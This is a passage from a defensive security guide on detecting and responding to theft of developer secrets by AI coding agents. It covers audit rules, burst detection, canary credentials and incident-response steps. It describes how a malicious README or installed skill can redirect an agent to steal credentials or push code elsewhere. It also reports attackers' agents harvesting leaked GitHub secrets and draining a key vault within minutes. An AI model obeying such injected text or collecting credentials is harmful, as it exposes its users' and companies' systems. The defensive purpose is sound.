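### What the setup costs and what it leaves open

Jonas loses some convenience. His agent can no longer look at production logs, restart a server or copy a function from another project. He has to edit the proxy's list when the project needs a new host and replace the GitHub token every month. Someone who works alone on small projects may prefer to use the built-in sandbox and block reading outside the project. This takes a few minutes to set up and still protects the keys from most mistakes and injected commands.

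The containers also don't protect the shop's source code. An attacker who controls the agent through a malicious README could give the agent a different token and have it push the code to another GitHub repository. The npm registry accepts uploads too, so a company that needs tighter limits could replace it with a read-only internal copy.

GitHub's automated build jobs may start as soon as the agent pushes a branch, and they may run scripts the agent has just changed, with access to secrets that the container never had. Jonas's company should give production secrets only to jobs that run from the main branch, after someone has reviewed the change.

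## Detecting collection and responding to it

The agent in Jonas's container can still read a GitHub token, and some of his colleagues run their agents without a container. His company therefore needs a way to detect when something has collected secrets and a plan for responding. Detection is hard because collecting a key only requires opening a file, which developers' tools do all day.

### What the operating system can record

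A file doesn't contain a record of which programs have read it. Linux stores a last access time, but usually updates it at most once a day if the file hasn't changed, and the time doesn't show which program read the file. An administrator therefore has to turn on logging of file reads before an incident.

| System | How to record reads | What a record contains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Audit rules on chosen files and folders | Program, process and parent process numbers, user, time | Shows that a program opened the file, not how much it read |
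| macOS | A security product that uses Apple's Endpoint Security framework; `eslogger` prints the same events | Program, its code signature, its parent, the file | Needs administrator rights and full disk access |
| Windows | The "Audit File System" policy plus an audit entry on each file or folder | Account, program, file, type of access (event 4663) | Sysmon, Microsoft's free monitoring tool, has no event for ordinary file reads |

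On Linux, these two rules cover Jonas's keys and his shell history:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home/jonas/.ssh -F perm=r -F key=ssh-read
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/home/jonas/.bash_history -F perm=r -F key=history-read
```

The user name in these records doesn't distinguish the agent from Jonas, because the agent runs under his account. The process that opened the file is more informative. If the model requested a command to print a key, the record names the program that printed it. A shell started that program, and the harness started the shell. The shell may have exited long before anyone tries to trace this chain, so the company should also record each program as it starts.

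A familiar program name doesn't prove that a file read was harmless. CyberProof, a security company, investigated an incident in which a legitimate, digitally signed coding agent stole credentials because of a skill someone had installed. An agent that gets a signature from ssh-agent never opens the key file, so this use of the key doesn't appear in file-access records, and the only trace may be the login on the server.

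### Bursts of searching and outgoing connections

A process that collects secrets usually opens many of them within seconds. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware, for example, works through a fixed list of paths. A useful detection rule counts how many kinds of secret a process and its descendants open within a minute. A git client has good reason to open an SSH key, but not to open AWS credentials and shell history straight afterwards.

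Attacks with ARTEX, the penetration testing framework that found GitGuardian's planted credentials, are just as fast. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) examines the framework after several state-backed and criminal groups had adopted it. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, Microsoft observed ARTEX agents reading .env files and private keys on machines they had entered, and considers bursts of traffic at machine speed the most reliable sign of ARTEX. Blocking IP addresses and user-agent strings works less well because attackers often change them.

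This advantage may not last. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said such frameworks "trade stealth for speed" but warned that later ones may be built for stealth. An agent that opened one file an hour would not trigger a rule that detects bursts of file access.

Outgoing connections are easier to record, because a firewall or proxy can log the destination and volume without decrypting anything. Grok Build's upload of more than 5 GiB would have stood out. But an Ed25519 private key file is only about 400 bytes, so volume won't reveal its theft. A better signal is a process that opens a key and then contacts a host that is new to the laptop. That signal would probably have missed the s1ngularity attack, which uploaded stolen data to GitHub, a host most developers' laptops already contact.

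### What the transcript adds

Operating system records show which file a program opened, and the agent transcript can show why. The transcript often includes the README or error message that led the model to request the command, and an investigator can then search other laptops for the same text.

A transcript can miss uploads like Grok Build's, because harness code that runs outside the conversation with the model doesn't have to record anything in the transcript. The transcript also misses files that a script opens but doesn't print, and malware running as the user can edit or delete it.

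The two kinds of record are therefore most useful together. If the audit log shows that something under the harness opened a private key and the transcript has no matching command, the investigator should suspect a script, a hook or the harness itself. The audit log and the transcript should both go to a server where the agent can't change them. Few people should have access to that server, since transcripts contain secrets.

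### Why most alerts on key reads are false

SSH opens a private key for an ordinary login, and git does the same whenever it contacts the code host over SSH. Many editors fetch changes in the background every few minutes. The shell opens its history file in each new terminal window, and a backup program opens every file it copies.

Suppose a company has 100 laptops, and legitimate programs open a key or history file 300 times a day on each. That makes 30,000 legitimate reads a day. The company's detector is good and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of them. Real collections happen five times in a year of 250 working days, or 0.02 times a day, and the detector catches 80% of them, with one alert each. The share of alerts that are real is:

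(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 30,000 × 0.001) = 0.016 / 30.016 ≈ 0.05%

Over the year the company gets four real alerts and 7,500 false ones. Reviewing the false alerts at five minutes each takes 625 hours, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully long before the first real one arrives.

A more sensitive detector wouldn't help much, because catching all five incidents would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 0.07%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in about 1.9 million reads.

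In practice, false alarms repeat, which makes them easier to remove. The company can exclude a backup program that runs at the same hour every night, identifying it by its signature or full path so that malware can't avoid detection by copying its name. Excluding SSH is riskier, because the company would then miss an agent that runs ssh to use a key.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake or powerless secret that a defender plants so that its use raises an alarm. It avoids most of this noise because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The next table compares a year of alerts at the same company, again with invented figures.

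| Alert | False alarms | Incidents caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags a read of a key or history file | 7,500 | 4 of 5 | 0.05% |
| One process opens three kinds of secret within a minute | 50 | 3 of 5 | 6% |
| Someone tries a canary credential | 2 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

The canary catches the fewest incidents, but people will still take its alarms seriously in December.

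Some evidence suggests that canaries work against attackers' agents. @IT reports that Microsoft saw less attack traffic and detected attacks with high precision when it used decoys and planted credentials. Amazon has also used decoys against ARTEX. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that servers imitating language model services received requests from attackers' agents between October 3 and November 5, 2026, and that these requests contained records of the attackers' campaigns.

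Canary credentials should go where a thief looks first but the owner's tools don't look. An AWS canary can be an extra named profile in the credentials file, but it shouldn't be the default profile, because it would then raise an alarm whenever the owner forgot to specify another. The key should belong to an identity with no permissions, in an account that logs refused requests. Canaries can also go in the .env file of an abandoned project or in a line of shell history that contains a decoy database login, though the shell eventually drops old lines.

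An SSH canary takes slightly more work. Jonas's company creates a new key pair that it uses nowhere else and sets up a small server that holds nothing of value and has no route to the company's network. One account there accepts the key, with this line in its authorized_keys file:

```
restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/canary-alarm" ssh-ed25519 AAAA...EXAMPLE
```

With these restrictions, a visitor can only set off the alarm script, which should ignore anything they send. The private key goes into Jonas's .ssh directory without a passphrase so that a thief can try it, and an entry in his SSH config file names the decoy server.

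The canary key file needs a nonstandard name, such as backup_ed25519, because SSH could offer a key with a standard name to Jonas's real servers during ordinary logins. Those servers should also check for the canary key's fingerprint, since a thief may try the key there first. This may require OpenSSH's `LogLevel VERBOSE` setting, because the default level doesn't reliably log refused keys. Somebody should then trigger the alarm once from another machine to check that it reaches a person.

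The canary triggers no alert if an attacker copies the whole .ssh directory but tries only the real key, or while someone who bought the stolen files waits six months to use them. It also triggers no alert when an agent reads it and sends it to the model's provider. An alert on reads of the canary file would catch some of these cases, but would also raise false alarms from backups and the company's own secret scans. A careful thief can also recognise AWS canary keys from well-known services without using them, because an AWS key ID encodes the account it belongs to.

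### How quickly attackers use a secret

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which programs use to log in to cloud services. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organizations.

In one case from Microsoft's investigation, an agent started taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service that stores companies' secrets, five minutes after it began searching GitHub. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored article by GitGuardian, retells the sequence. A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because it had used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one, without human help.

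Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from a single case and isn't an average. That time starts with the search, so it doesn't show how long the secret had been public. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general and doesn't name ARTEX. The secret came from a public repository, so nobody had to break into a laptop to get it.

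Still, other cases were nearly as fast. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes one from Google in which attackers using agent frameworks went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

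Owners often take years to rotate leaked secrets, as GitGuardian's retest of secrets from 2022 showed. Large companies with security teams can be slow too. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that attackers stole secrets from Microsoft's automated GitHub workflows in mid-May 2026, and that Microsoft apparently never rotated them. About a month later, the same attackers allegedly used the stolen secrets to compromise 73 of Microsoft's repositories.

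These examples involve secrets that nobody revoked in time. They don't show how long a company takes to respond to an alarm, and a team that has rehearsed may need only minutes. But even a ten-minute response would have been too late in the Key Vault case. Against an attack that fast, a company has to limit beforehand what each secret can do, or have software revoke it automatically.

Automatic revocation suits canary alarms because few of them are false. An alarm from Jonas's canary could immediately suspend his cloud login and code host tokens, and if the alarm were false, he would lose perhaps an hour's work. The company shouldn't connect the same alarm to the credentials that run its online shop, because anyone who stole the canary could then take the shop offline by using it.

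### What to do after an alarm

If an attacker may have the secrets, the company should work in this order:

1. **Stop the agent and isolate the laptop.** Close the harness and any background processes it started, and disconnect Wi-Fi, cables and the VPN. Leave the laptop switched on, because some evidence exists only in memory.
2. **Preserve the records.** Copy the transcripts, the harness's logs, the shell history and the system's logs to encrypted storage. Don't restart the harness first, since it may delete old transcripts when it starts.
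3. **List everything the agent could read.** Use the latest inventory, and add environment variables and keys unlocked in ssh-agent.
4. **Revoke the most powerful secrets first, from a clean machine.** A new secret created on the infected laptop could go the same way as the old one.
5. **Remove the old public keys from servers and code hosts,** and close sessions that are already open.
6. **Look for access the attacker has added.** Check for unfamiliar SSH keys, accounts, tokens and roles.
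7. **Review how each secret was used,** starting from the earliest moment the agent could have read it.

Isolating the laptop comes first, before revocation, partly because Mini Shai-Hulud can wipe the home directory when a stolen token stops working. Isolation takes a minute or two. Preserving records can take hours if it includes copying the whole disk, and revocation shouldn't wait for that. Two people can preserve records and revoke credentials at the same time. Someone working alone should isolate the laptop, which keeps most of the evidence in place, and then start revoking from another machine.

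The evidence isn't good enough to list only the files that the agent was seen to open in the third step, though that would save a lot of work. The audit rules may not cover every file, and the transcript doesn't record what scripts open. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) explains that the agent OpenClaw inherits the trust of its machine and of the identities it can use. A defender can list those identities to identify what may need replacing.

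The list also shows what a sandbox is worth. If the agent ran directly on Jonas's laptop, it could read nine of the ten working secrets he had found there, plus an encrypted copy of the tenth. In his container, it could read one GitHub token, a model API key with a spending cap and the password to some sample data, so he could finish revoking in a few minutes. (If malicious code might have escaped the container, the longer list applies.)

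Jonas can replace an encrypted SSH key after the others if its passphrase is strong and malware had no chance to record him typing it. If the key was unlocked in ssh-agent, the attacker may have used it to log in without copying it, so the servers still need checking.

The sixth step matters because an intruder who has added a credential no longer needs the stolen one. @IT describes a case in Microsoft's ARTEX report in which attackers added credentials to an application and then gave it the Global Administrator role, which controls a company's whole Microsoft cloud directory. Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud wide breach* (2026) describes another intruder who tried to add credentials to an application's identity but failed because the compromised account lacked the permissions to do so.

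Reviewing past use takes the longest. A thief with a valid secret logs in normally, so alerts on failed logins don't help. For SSH keys, the company can search its servers' logs for the key's fingerprint and compare the source addresses and times with the owner's habits. For Jonas's npm token, it should compare every release since the exposure with the source code. If the logs don't go back far enough, the company can't conclude that nobody used the secret.

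If malicious code ran on the laptop, reinstalling the system is safer than cleaning it. The restored files shouldn't include the old agent settings and hooks, which could restart the malware.

### A secret that only the model provider received

Most of these steps are unnecessary if the agent read a secret while doing its work and sent the text only to the model's provider. The provider has agreed to terms about how it may use the data and has little reason to log in to Jonas's database. But it may keep the text for weeks or years, and an intruder or a careless employee could find it.

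| | Model provider | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop | Stays in use once the agent can no longer read the secret | Isolate it |
| Order of replacement | Set up the new secret, then revoke the old one | Revoke the old secret first and accept that something may break |
| Reasonable deadline | A day for production secrets, a week or two for the rest | Minutes for the most powerful |
| Logs | A quick check for unfamiliar use | A full review since the earliest possible exposure |

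The deadlines are a matter of judgment, and a company with strict rules on customer data may need shorter ones. Some secrets need no action, such as Jonas's test database password or a token that expires within the hour.

Asking the provider to delete the session is sensible, but the company still needs to rotate the exposed secrets because it can't check that every copy is gone. The same goes for files that a harness uploads to its maker, as Grok Build did. If the provider later reports a breach, any secret that the company hasn't yet replaced counts as exposed to an attacker.

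It isn't always clear who received a secret. Some developers send their requests through a cheap third-party service that resells access to models, and an MCP server may pass data to an unknown operator. If there is no contract with the recipient and no known company behind the address, it is safer to assume that an attacker has the secret.

Before issuing new secrets, the company has to fix whatever exposed the old ones. In the NordLayer case, new passwords put in the same configuration file would also have gone to the provider in the next session.
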